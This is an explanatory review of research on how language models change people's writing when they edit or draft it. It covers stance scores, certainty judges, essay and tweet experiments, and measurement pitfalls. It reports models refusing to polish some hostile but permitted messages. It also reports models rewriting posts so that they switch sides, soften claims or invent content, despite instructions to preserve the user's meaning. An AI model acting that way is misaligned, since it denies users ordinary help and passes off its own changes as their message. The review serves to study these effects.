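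Those percentages measure only which side a text is on. A score's distance from 0.5 reflects the classifiers' confidence, which the researchers treat as the strength of the opinion. Confidence and strength often go together, but an ironic post and a balanced summary could both score 0.5. Tone could also affect the score. If posts against feminism were ruder than posts in favour, softening a post's tone might raise its score without changing its claim.

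Tsirtsis and colleagues partly addressed this worry by instructing the editing models to adopt a range of ideological viewpoints. The measured shifts changed in the expected directions. For instance, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The score therefore responds to opinion, though it might also respond to tone.

A researcher could instead ask a language model to rate each text from 1 to 9. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that the ratings bunch on a few numbers. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate how negative a set of campaign advertisements were, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. With ratings bunched like this, a small shift in a text may not change its score, while a slightly larger one could move it from 1 to 8.

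Licht and colleagues got better results by having the model compare two texts at a time. Scores improved further when they used the probability p(k) that the model gave to each possible rating k, instead of only its likeliest answer:

score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k)

Suppose a model gives a draft a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, and gives the rewrite 80% and 20%. The most likely rating is 6 both times, but the weighted score falls from 6.4 to 6.2.

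### Shift, slope and neutral point

Once a draft has a stance score x and its rewrite a score y, the shift is the rewrite's score minus the draft's:

shift = y − x

A positive shift is a move toward support. The obvious next step is to average the shifts over many drafts, but this can hide a great deal. Suppose two models edit the same four drafts:

| Draft | Model A's rewrite | Shift | Model B's rewrite | Shift |
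|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | +0.16 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | +0.08 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.16 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Average | | 0 | | +0.1 |

Model A weakened the position in every draft, but its average change is zero because the changes to drafts on opposing sides cancel out. A reader who compared only the averages would conclude that model B changes opinions and model A doesn't.

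An equation that Tsirtsis and colleagues use in a theoretical model of opinion on social networks separates the two patterns:

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The slope m is how much of the difference between drafts remains in the rewrites. Model A's most extreme drafts were 0.8 apart and their rewrites were 0.48 apart, so m is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. The neutral point ν is the score that the model leaves unchanged and moves other scores toward. For model A, ν is 0.5, so a draft at 0.1 comes back at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

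A model that flattens opinions toward the middle has a slope below 1 and a neutral point near 0.5. Model B's slope is exactly 1 because it moves every draft by the same amount. It has no neutral point because it changes every score. A slope above 1 would mean a model pushes opinions further apart.

A model can flatten opinions and favour one side at once. If m is 0.6 and ν is 0.8, the four drafts come back at 0.38, 0.5, 0.74 and 0.86. The two opposing drafts move a long way toward support, while the strongest supporting draft loses a little. The average shift is 0.12, and it follows from the equation:

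average shift = (1 − m) × (ν − average draft score)

The average therefore depends on which drafts the researcher collected, as well as on the model. If a researcher gave model A only the drafts at 0.7 and 0.9, the average shift would be −0.12, and the model would appear biased against the proposal. With only the drafts at 0.1 and 0.3, it would appear equally biased in favour. Tsirtsis and colleagues used equal numbers of posts from each side where they had enough, and their statistical analysis includes a term for the side each post started on.

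The slope can also fall below 1 when the model has flattened nothing. A draft that scores 0.97 can't rise by 0.1, so the limits of the scale compress the scores of strong opinions. Measurement error also lowers the slope. Some drafts score very high partly because the classifier overrates a turn of phrase, which almost any rewording will lose. If errors like this account for a fifth of the variance in draft scores, and faithful rewordings introduce unrelated errors, the slope for those rewordings would be about 0.8. A researcher can check for these effects by scoring rewordings that people have confirmed to be faithful and using their slope as the baseline.

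### Asking a model which version sounds surer

A stance score can't show whether a writer's doubts survived. "This treatment may help" and "This treatment helps" are on the same side, and a classifier could give them similar scores. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in expressed certainty as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(draft)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. They report the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero, and split it into rises and falls.

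The difficulty is finding c. Belem and colleagues first tried classifiers that score one text at a time, and found that the scores ran out of room near the top. A sentence saying that some findings "suggested" the importance of liver disease in a condition called SMA scored 0.997. When the findings "strongly support" it, the score was 0.999. The researchers therefore estimate δ directly, by having a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions:

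1. The judge receives the two versions as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which is the original.
2. It explains which expressions make each text sound more or less certain, then chooses from five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. The researchers run the comparison again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both runs favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer stands. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

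The final answers become numbers from −2, where the original sounds clearly more certain, to 2, where the rewrite does.

Judging each pair in both orders matters because a judge's answer can depend on which text comes first. For paraphrases of scientific findings, the two runs conflicted in 7 to 13% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrase. When researchers gave these conflicts to a stronger model, it called about half of them ties and failed to resolve another third, which supports counting conflicts as ties.

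Belem and colleagues also tested an early version of the judge on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately changed. The edits were small enough that a typical pair had a cosine similarity close to 1. The judge identified 99 of 100 sentences made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. It did less well on 100 pairs where nothing was supposed to have changed, labeling 62 as ties, giving conflicting answers on 25, and reporting a change in 13. Some of what the method counts as distortion is therefore probably noise.

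### What low agreement between people implies

To compare the final judge with people, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 adults online and excluded nine who failed attention or speed checks. The remaining 129 each compared 20 of 240 pairs, so about eleven people judged each pair. Each pair was a scientific finding and a model's paraphrase or news-style version of it.

People agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each person's answers typically had a correlation of 0.34 with the average answer of the others, while the judge's had a correlation of 0.47 with the consensus.

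The judge therefore predicts the consensus better than one randomly chosen person does, but such a person predicts it poorly. With a correlation of 0.47, a verdict on any particular sentence can easily be wrong. A single verdict that a rewrite sounds "slightly" more certain is weak evidence, whether it comes from this judge or from a colleague.

Averages over hundreds of rewrites are more trustworthy than individual scores. Random errors still make some rewrites that kept the writer's position look as if they changed it, which inflates the total share of changed rewrites. If the errors are as likely to go up as down, they also make rises and falls look more equal than they are. A large imbalance between rises and falls is therefore stronger evidence than the total, unless the judge is biased in one direction.

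Some of the disagreement may not be error, because readers interpret the same hedge differently. They agree more readily on larger changes. When three of the researchers labelled the deliberately altered sentences, their agreement was about 0.74 for sentences whose certainty had been raised or lowered, but only 0.22 for those meant to keep the same certainty.

This validation covers single sentences about science. Belem and colleagues haven't validated their method as thoroughly on longer documents, and it may not work as well on an angry op-ed. The judge also compares only how firmly claims are stated. If a rewrite reversed a finding and stated the reversal just as firmly, "no clear difference" would be the right answer.

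A judge asked the broader question of whether a rewrite preserves meaning may also miss a changed claim when the text around it has been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the result preserved the meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in the other, a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first condition and 60 of 77 in the second. The other three models also approved more of the altered passages after rewording.

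In one case, DeepSeek labelled the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and still approved the passage. Kaliutau then gave the judges a checklist that included qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims. Wrong approvals fell to 19 of 80 for Gemma 4 31B and to one or none for each of the other judges. But the experiment didn't include a set of faithful full paraphrases, so the checklist may also lead judges to reject good ones.

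### Designing a fair test

The test drafts should come from people writing without a model's help. If a draft already contains a chatbot's phrasing, a second chatbot may change little, and even a good measure will then understate the shift. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this by using 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Tsirtsis and colleagues used Twitter posts from a dataset published in 2016. However, models may have seen old public texts in training.

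A test also needs some idea of how much change is normal. The 2021 essays include the students' own second drafts. Students and models worked from the same expert comments, so Abdulhai and colleagues could compare a student's revision with a model's revision of the same essay. The students' revisions typically had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 from their first drafts, which provides a baseline for judging whether a model's 0.5 is high.

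A human revision is a baseline for the size of a change, but it doesn't show that the change was faithful, because students may change their minds between drafts and a model shouldn't do that for them. The comparison also works only if the person was doing a similar task. Belem and colleagues compared models' news-style sentences with what journalists had written about the same findings, but they point out that the journalists may have had other goals and more context.

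The choice of instruction can determine the result. Testing only "improve this" can't show whether a more careful request would have been safe, and testing only "fix the grammar" reveals little about heavier edits. Abdulhai and colleagues used five kinds of instruction: correct the grammar, make minimal edits, revise generally, complete the essay and expand it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) covers five reasons for rewriting academic text, with five wordings of each request. It also adds an instruction to preserve the meaning, and four researchers checked whether the rewrites did so in a sample of 282 claims.

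Telling a model to preserve meaning changes what a test can show. Tsirtsis and colleagues told every model to keep the user's voice and meaning, so any shift they found happened despite that instruction. Belem and colleagues kept their main prompts simple to imitate everyday users, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

Models choose words partly at random, so one rewrite may not be typical. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected five rewrites of each post for each of three prompts, which gives fifteen per post, minus any refusals. Rewrites of the same post aren't independent evidence, so their analysis allows each post and each prompt to have its own typical shift. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. Certainty changed more often when Belem and colleagues made models always pick the most likely next word.

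Researchers also have to decide how to treat rewrites that end up on the other side of the question. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these out of their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their own view. This is sensible for a study of what reaches a social network, but it removes some of the largest shifts. For example, a draft that moves from 0.3 to 0.45 is included in the average, while one that moves from 0.3 to 0.6 is excluded.

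Excluding posts that switch sides can remove a large share of the data. When Gemma 3 12B edited posts against feminism, the classifiers put 61% of the results on the supporting side, while fewer than 1% of posts in favour switched the other way. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated their analysis with the switched posts included and reached similar conclusions. In a study of whether an editing model is faithful, the number of switches is a result and should be reported with the average shift. A person should also read a sample of the switched posts, because some may be classification errors, since the same classifiers put about 18% of human-written posts on feminism on the wrong side.

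## Essays and personal writing: what drafting and editing do

The main evidence that language models make people's opinions more neutral comes from an experiment in which people wrote an essay from scratch. Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to answer the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 with a chatbot next to the text box. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

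Of the 55 people with the chatbot, 28 counted as light users because they estimated that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat records supported the estimate. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group.

That figure compares two percentages. If 20% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Abdulhai and colleagues show the shares only in a chart, and their introduction describes the result as a 70% change in stance, which readers could easily misread as 70% of the essays changing. They also give two p-values for the result, 0.017 in one place and 0.036 in another. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if heavy use made no difference. Both are below the usual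 threshold of 0.05, but neither is overwhelming evidence in a comparison of about 70 people.

Heavy users rated their essays somewhat less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported about as much struggle with the writing, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have made the task feel easier. An earlier version of the paper, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, had 50 participants. Its abstract reports the same losses of voice and creativity but doesn't mention neutral essays.

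Light users gave ratings much like the control group's. Their essays also appeared similar in content, since they were scattered among the control group's in a plot of the essays' embeddings. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a part of the plot with no control essays.

### Who leaned on the chatbot

Abdulhai and colleagues randomised only access to the chatbot, and participants decided how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money may have been happier to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. We therefore can't conclude from this study that letting a model write the text makes an essay neutral, or that asking it for advice is harmless.

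Random assignment supports comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, access to the chatbot raised the share of neutral essays by about 34%, half the headline figure. A study of 100 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

The researchers also didn't ask people beforehand what they thought about money and happiness. The opening questionnaire covered only attitudes to AI, writing habits and experience with chatbots. We therefore can't tell whether anyone who believed that money brings happiness ended up with an essay that took no side. Heavy users said the essays were less in their own voice, but a writer can feel that way about the phrasing and still accept the conclusion.

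The chat records published with the paper suggest how neutral text could get into essays. One light user asked "How does money lead to happiness?", which assumes that it does. The chatbot answered that the relationship is "complex and multifaceted" and that money doesn't guarantee happiness. The writer used some of its arguments but still wrote that money "can certainly lead to happiness", while not being the main factor. Pasting in the answer would have produced a summary-style essay.

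Another light user already had a draft, which said that happiness "may depend" on other things in life but also that "money is not needed for happiness". The chatbot suggested "money is not strictly necessary for happiness", and the writer used it. The new wording is a little weaker, but the draft was already balanced, so the chatbot doesn't fully explain why the final essay was balanced.

Using a model to judge the essays adds some uncertainty. One person in the control group argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, housing or medical care, but not when people use it to look rich. A judge could reasonably call that a qualified yes or a neutral answer. If essays written by models include more conditions of this kind, the count of neutral essays depends partly on how GPT-4o classifies qualified answers.

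This experiment mostly tested drafting. A heavy user could ask for an entire essay, and then the model had no position to preserve unless the user supplied one. The result is a warning to people who have a model write an opinion piece before they decide what they think, but it is weaker evidence about how a model changes a finished argument.

### Editing 86 finished drafts

Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment started from the 86 essays that students had written in 2021. Each argued for or against self-driving cars and was meant for the opinion page of a local newspaper. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the drafts with the same expert comments the students had used.

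The models changed far more than the students did. These are the results for the instruction "Revise the essay":

| Measure | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary change (Jensen-Shannon divergence) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 for Claude, nearly triple the students' level for GPT-5-mini |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% change | 40 to 60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% change | 57 to 90% more |
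| Positive words | Typically under 5% change | 37 to 54% more |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% change | 24 to 38% more |

When students revised their own essays, the essays moved in many directions on the embedding plot, while each model moved nearly all of them the same way. GPT-5-mini moved the essays into a region where no student's essay had been, before or after revision. The models also used more of the formal, analytical vocabulary that people associate with reports.

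According to the paper, these changes persist even when the models make "minimal edits", but the prompt for that condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model could replace every sentence and still follow this prompt. Claude changed more of the vocabulary under it than when asked to revise the essay, with an average divergence of 0.57.

The request to revise for grammar came closest to a minimal edit and changed the essays much less. On one embedding measure, GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.05 when asked to revise for grammar, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 under the "minimal" instruction. Some grammar edits still changed a student's claim, including the one that reversed a comparison between benefits and drawbacks, but judging by the averages, asking for proofreading seems less risky than asking for a rewrite.

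The paper's summaries exaggerate two other results. The introduction reports that positive and negative language roughly doubled, but the detailed results show increases of between a quarter and a half. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that AI-written peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference gave higher scores. The abstract gives the difference as a full point, but the results section gives it as only 0.3 points (4.43 against 4.13).

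### Toward self-driving cars, perhaps

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models moved the edited essays toward supporting self-driving cars. The essays about money, by contrast, became neutral.

Only a handful of examples support this direction. The researchers used a model judge to label the positions in the essays about money, but they report no such labels for the essays about cars, before or after editing. The shared movement on the embedding plot could reflect style alone, so it can't confirm the direction. The examples are also mixed. GPT-5-mini made one supportive essay firmer, but the essay by the student who called the cars a hindrance still opposed them after GPT-5-mini edited it.

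The increase in positive words is also weak evidence that the models were writing more enthusiastically. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words using a dictionary that links each one to emotions such as trust and fear. The sentence "We can't trust these cars to keep children safe" argues against the cars, but it has two words that such a dictionary would probably count as positive. Negative words also increased, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

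The models may pull each text toward the answer they would give if asked directly, which could explain the results of both experiments. For money and happiness, that answer seems to be that the matter is complex, so texts would move toward about 0.5 on a stance scale. For self-driving cars, the answer may be careful adoption, so texts would move toward a somewhat higher point. A researcher could test this by asking each model for its view on many topics and checking whether essays move toward that view. Abdulhai and colleagues used one topic per experiment, so their data can't show whether the direction depends on the topic.

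### Less variety, much the same content

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The rewrites were less varied in style, but the researchers concluded that the models had kept the content.

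They scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50% across datasets and models, which means the typical distance from the mean fell by about 11 to 29%. But when Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of scientific abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, and when Gemini rephrased Reddit stories, the drop was too small to rule out chance.

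To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, Sourati and colleagues compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite. The similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This is compatible with the drop in variance because variance measures how much the texts differ from each other, while similarity measures how close each text is to its own rewrite. Suppose three stories have complexity scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their rewrites score 0.36, 0.5 and 0.64. The variance has halved, but each story can still have the same characters and plot.

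In one of the paper's examples, the original text describes a character who is strapped to a wooden chair but can still twist from side to side. When told to write academically, GPT-3.5 gave the character "limited torsional mobility", and when told to use plain language, it wrote "I could still turn my body side to side". The tone of the two versions is very different, but the character's situation is the same.

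Sourati and colleagues' results also don't contradict the evidence that models change positions. Their similarity measure could stay above 0.95 even if a rewrite weakened an essay's main claim. That cut-off is also hard to interpret alone, because each embedding model has its own scale. *Voice Under Revision* used a different embedding model and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 for rewrites of personal stories, against 0.22 for random pairs, which the author took as evidence that the content had survived. Neither a story about a captive nor a typical abstract takes a side on a public controversy, so these texts gave the models few opinions to distort.

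Another part of Sourati and colleagues' study does hint that rewriting changes what readers would infer about a writer. They trained classifiers to predict an author's age, personality, political party and other traits from their writing, then tested them on rewritten texts. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. The classifiers more often misclassified authors as older or male, and Republicans as Democrats.

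This could mean that the rewrites moved political texts to the left, but the classifiers may have been responding to style. They were also not very good at identifying parties even in the original texts, scoring 0.66 when guessing would have scored 0.49. A stance score for each text would be better evidence.

The models in this study were old by the time it came out in August 2026. *Voice Under Revision* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 personal stories averaging 244 words and found the same convergence. When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models changed all 13 measured stylistic features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Gemini's and Claude's rewrites were so uniform in style that a program could match only 1 to 2% of them to their originals, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4.

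Some of these changes affect how a writer argues, even in a personal story. Words that connect causes and effects, such as "because" and "therefore", became less common, while abstract nouns, such as "situation" and "realization", became more common. Narrators also spent less time describing events as they happened and more time looking back on what they had learned. If a model did this to the Mill Street letter, it might replace "drivers have hit three people" with a reflection on the situation at the crossing, and the council would have less reason to act.

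A rewrite can also make a personal claim more dramatic. In another story, the narrator checks on a stranger who has changed their username to "disgusting trash", and explains that they love to keep the people around them happy. Claude was told to preserve the author's voice, but it changed this to a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay. That sounds closer to a compulsion than to the pleasant trait the narrator described, and they might not recognise themselves in it.

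### What polishing removes from a message

Editing can make texts more alike without removing anything a reader needs. If an editor fixes the spelling in ten people's complaints about the same late train, the messages become more similar, but readers can still tell who is furious and who is only mildly annoyed. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested whether LLM polishing preserves such differences.

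They used tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news that people had rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four small models rewrote each message in response to "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Chen and Chen then trained classifiers to stand in for readers, and checked how well each classifier's judgment of the polished message matched the human rating of the original. They call the result retention:

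retention = correlation with the ratings after polishing / correlation before polishing

For toxicity, the classifier's judgments correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, so retention was 42% (0.345 / 0.83).

As a control, Chen and Chen had a program translate each message into German and back, which rewords the message but isn't meant to improve it.

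| Method | Words changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Emotional intensity retained | Irony retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 98% | 101% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 101% |
| Translation and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 76% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 93% | 101% |

Back-translation and Qwen2.5-7B changed similar amounts of text, but back-translation lost 8% of the toxicity signal and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24%. Rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the model's larger loss. The two preserved the politeness signal about equally well, so there is less reason to blame polishing for any loss there.

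Most of the lost information was about the harshest messages. Among the milder comments, each extra unit of toxicity in the original added 0.59 units to the toxicity of Llama's polished version. Above a certain level, each extra unit added only 0.06, so very hostile comments sounded much like moderately hostile ones after polishing. The paper's title refers to this pattern, which resembles how a sound engineer's compressor turns down the loudest parts of a recording to bring them closer to the rest.

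Readers could perhaps learn to allow for this. Chen and Chen retrained their classifiers on polished messages and recovered 39% of the lost toxicity signal and 54% of the lost politeness signal. Much of the rest probably can't be recovered, because messages that began with different levels of hostility now have nearly the same wording. Telling a model reader that an AI had polished the message and asking it what the original writer felt recovered only 6% of the toxicity signal.

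Llama removed all the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, and all the exclamation marks from 71%. Many writers would welcome these changes, but polishing can also remove a claim. In one comment from the study, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The polished version no longer blames a person, so even someone who thinks these incidents are pure bad luck could accept it.

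Llama also refused to polish 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity dataset, nearly all of them very hostile. The retention figures exclude these comments. If readers had received Llama's refusals in place of them, retention of toxicity would have been 31%.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, Llama retained 98% of the toxicity signal. When asked to make the message more professional, it changed 63% of the words and retained 28% of the signal. Asking it to keep the writer's exact tone and emotional intensity raised retention to 64%, though it still changed as many words as before. Given the same request, Qwen3-14B changed almost nothing.

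These results are about attitude more than position. A person can oppose a parking levy politely or rudely, and Chen and Chen didn't measure whether polishing changed which side of a dispute a message took. Their closest measure was whether a classifier could still tell positive, negative and neutral tweets apart, which it did about as well as before. All the readers in the study were models, and so were all the polishers except the translation program, with none larger than 14 billion parameters. People might notice hints of anger that the classifiers missed, and larger models might preserve more of the anger.

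### More emotional words, less intense feeling

Most news reports about AI flattening people's emotions go back to one study, which appears to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change. The rewrites of strongly positive and strongly negative tweets were both closer to neutral, according to *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, ScienceBlog's report on the PNAS Nexus paper. The researchers saw the same effect in Amazon reviews, and it persisted when they told the models to preserve the sentiment.

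Abdulhai and colleagues found more emotional words, both positive and negative, in essays after editing. *Voice Under Revision* used the same emotion dictionary on personal stories and found a 14% increase. In contrast, rewriting made climate tweets more neutral.

The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Wang and colleagues compared the original tweets with GPT-4's versions using VADER, a tool that combines the positive and negative words in a text into an overall score. VADER also treats capital letters, exclamation marks and words such as "very" as signs of stronger feeling, whereas an emotion dictionary only counts emotional words. If someone writes "This is an OUTRAGE!!!" and a model returns "This situation is deeply concerning and disappointing," the number of emotional words rises from one to two, but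 most readers would find the second version calmer.

The effect may also depend on how emotional the original text is. A student essay about self-driving cars is usually fairly calm, while people often tweet about climate change because they are angry or worried. A model that moves everything toward a moderately emotional style would add feeling to the essay and remove it from the tweet. Chen and Chen's results for distress fit this fairly well. After Llama polished the messages, the calmest sounded much more distressed and the most distressed only slightly more so, which raised the average and narrowed the range.

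However, Chen and Chen's trained classifier rated intense tweets about as intense after polishing as before, which doesn't fit the idea that models generally neutralise emotion. The difference from Wang and colleagues' results could come from the models, since Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 and Chen and Chen used much smaller ones, or from the measurement tools. If a polished tweet loses its exclamation marks but keeps its angry words, VADER will give it a milder score, while a classifier trained on human ratings may still detect the anger.

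The evidence that models remove hostility and profanity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remove emotion in general. Counting emotional words is a poor way to check an edit, because the count can rise while the text becomes milder. A better test is whether the complaint is as serious as it was in the draft.

A rewrite can keep a text's emotion label and still change its meaning. In *Meaning Preservation in LLM-Based Simplification of User-Generated Content*, Bezobrazova told a model to simplify Reddit comments for people with learning disabilities while keeping the same emotion, without softening or exaggerating it. One comment, "Fuck my life", became "I'm really upset right now." The new version names a feeling that the original only expressed, and it turns a complaint about the writer's whole life into one about a bad moment. Of the 50 simplified comments that Bezobrazova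 checked by hand, 33 kept the same emotion label, and she was confident that 17 of those had also kept their meaning.

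## Posts on contested issues: shifts toward one side

The essay experiments each covered one topic, but Tsirtsis and colleagues tested 13, from abortion to school uniforms. On most topics, models tended to move posts toward the same side, regardless of which side the writer was on.

Nine models from five families performed two tasks. In one, they rewrote Twitter posts in response to requests such as "Improve the following post". In the other, they turned a one-sentence argument from the web into a post. In both, the models had a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't normally see, to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

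Even so, many posts came back on the other side of the question. These are the rates for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent of the nine:

| Task and topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving a post** | | | | |
| Feminism | <1% | 61% | <1% | 19% |
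| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | <1% | 15% |
| Abortion | 2% | 17% | <1% | 6% |
| Hillary Clinton | <1% | 12% | <1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| **Drafting from an argument** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| Gun control | <1% | 32% | <1% | 21% |
| Nuclear energy | <1% | 27% | 2% | 11% |
| Marijuana legalization | 1% | 26% | 1% | 15% |
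| Minimum wage | 2% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Cloning | 3% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| School uniforms | 5% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 22% | <1% | 11% | 2% |

Some of these patterns hold for all nine models. The models turned 15 to 37% of arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it, and 11 to 23% of arguments for the death penalty into posts against it. On both issues, fewer than 3% went the other way. The climate figures are less reliable because very few posts in the dataset denied climate change.

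GPT-5.6 Luna switched far fewer posts than Gemma, but mostly in the same directions. Larger models didn't always switch fewer posts than smaller ones from the same family. The larger Llama model switched 42% of posts against feminism, compared with 52% for the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model switched 36%, compared with 30% for the smaller one.

The main analysis includes only posts that stayed on the same side. Even among these, Gemma shifted scores toward support on five of the six Twitter topics, all except atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that posts switched sides most often where they had already detected a shift, and usually in the same direction as that shift.

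Gemma's average shift favoured both Clinton and Trump. A general preference for liberal positions can't explain this. Polishing may make posts more positive about whatever they discuss, and the classifiers may label a positive tone as support.

### How a post changes sides

Some switches begin when the model takes a joke literally. One Twitter user told the United Nations that ice cracking in the summer was "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. In its rewrite, Ministral 3 8B invented new research showing that Arctic ice is thinning even in summer and ended with a hashtag calling for climate action. The post's stance score rose from 0.21 to 0.97, where 1 is full support.

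In other cases, the model seems to have replaced a harsh message with a pleasant one. One user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3 32B rewrote this as a question about whether people were ready to "embrace the power of experience". In another post, a user cheered on a woman and called abortion murder. Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite praised the woman's courage and added a pro-choice hashtag.

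Most writers would probably catch these changes if they reread the post, but a shift further toward their own side is easier to miss. One Clinton supporter wrote mainly to ask her campaign to stop emailing, adding "I love you, but I need my space." The original ended with a hashtag saying they were still voting for her, but Qwen3 32B's version says they "can't wait" to do so. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.98.

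### A model's stated opinion is a weak guide

To test whether models shift posts toward their own views, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored it the same way as the posts. Models that expressed more support for something also tended to shift posts further toward it. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41, which means a model's stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in its shifts.

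Atheism is the clearest case in which the models shifted posts away from the view they expressed when asked directly. They tended to speak favourably of atheism but usually shifted posts against it. For example, one user argued that God cannot exist because miracles are impossible. In its rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B added the objection that calling miracles impossible would "limit God's power".

The result may partly reflect which posts count as being against atheism. Many of them don't mention atheism. One quotes the commandments, and another is by someone nervous about becoming a vicar. Gemma 3 27B made the vicar post more religious by adding a request for prayers and "maybe a sign", which moved the post's score from 0.23 to 0.06. A model could add devotional language like this to match the writer's style, so the score may not reflect any view about whether God exists.

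A better way to predict how a chatbot will change a letter about gun control is therefore to have it rewrite two letters, one from each side, and compare the results. Its stated opinion on gun control is a poor predictor.

### Readers see firmer opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues used classifiers to score the posts and didn't test whether people would accept the edits. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested both how people reacted to the text and whether writers were willing to use it. In their main study, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

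About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, they judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI than when they wrote alone. The writers also came across as friendlier and less angry with AI assistance.

This is the opposite of stance-flattening, and it seems to conflict with the finding that people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, even if only as a number, while the heavy users in the essay experiment could ask for an essay without saying what they thought.

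The results are compatible with a shift toward one side, because extremity and direction are separate measurements. If a model moved every post about a proposal toward support, supporters would seem more extreme and opponents less extreme, so the average extremity might not change.

The 4.5-point figure also combines drafting with editing. Across 20 ratings of the writers and their text, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number and 10.2 when it received bullet points. It was 6.0 when the model improved a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. Giving the model a full draft reduced the distortion by about half.

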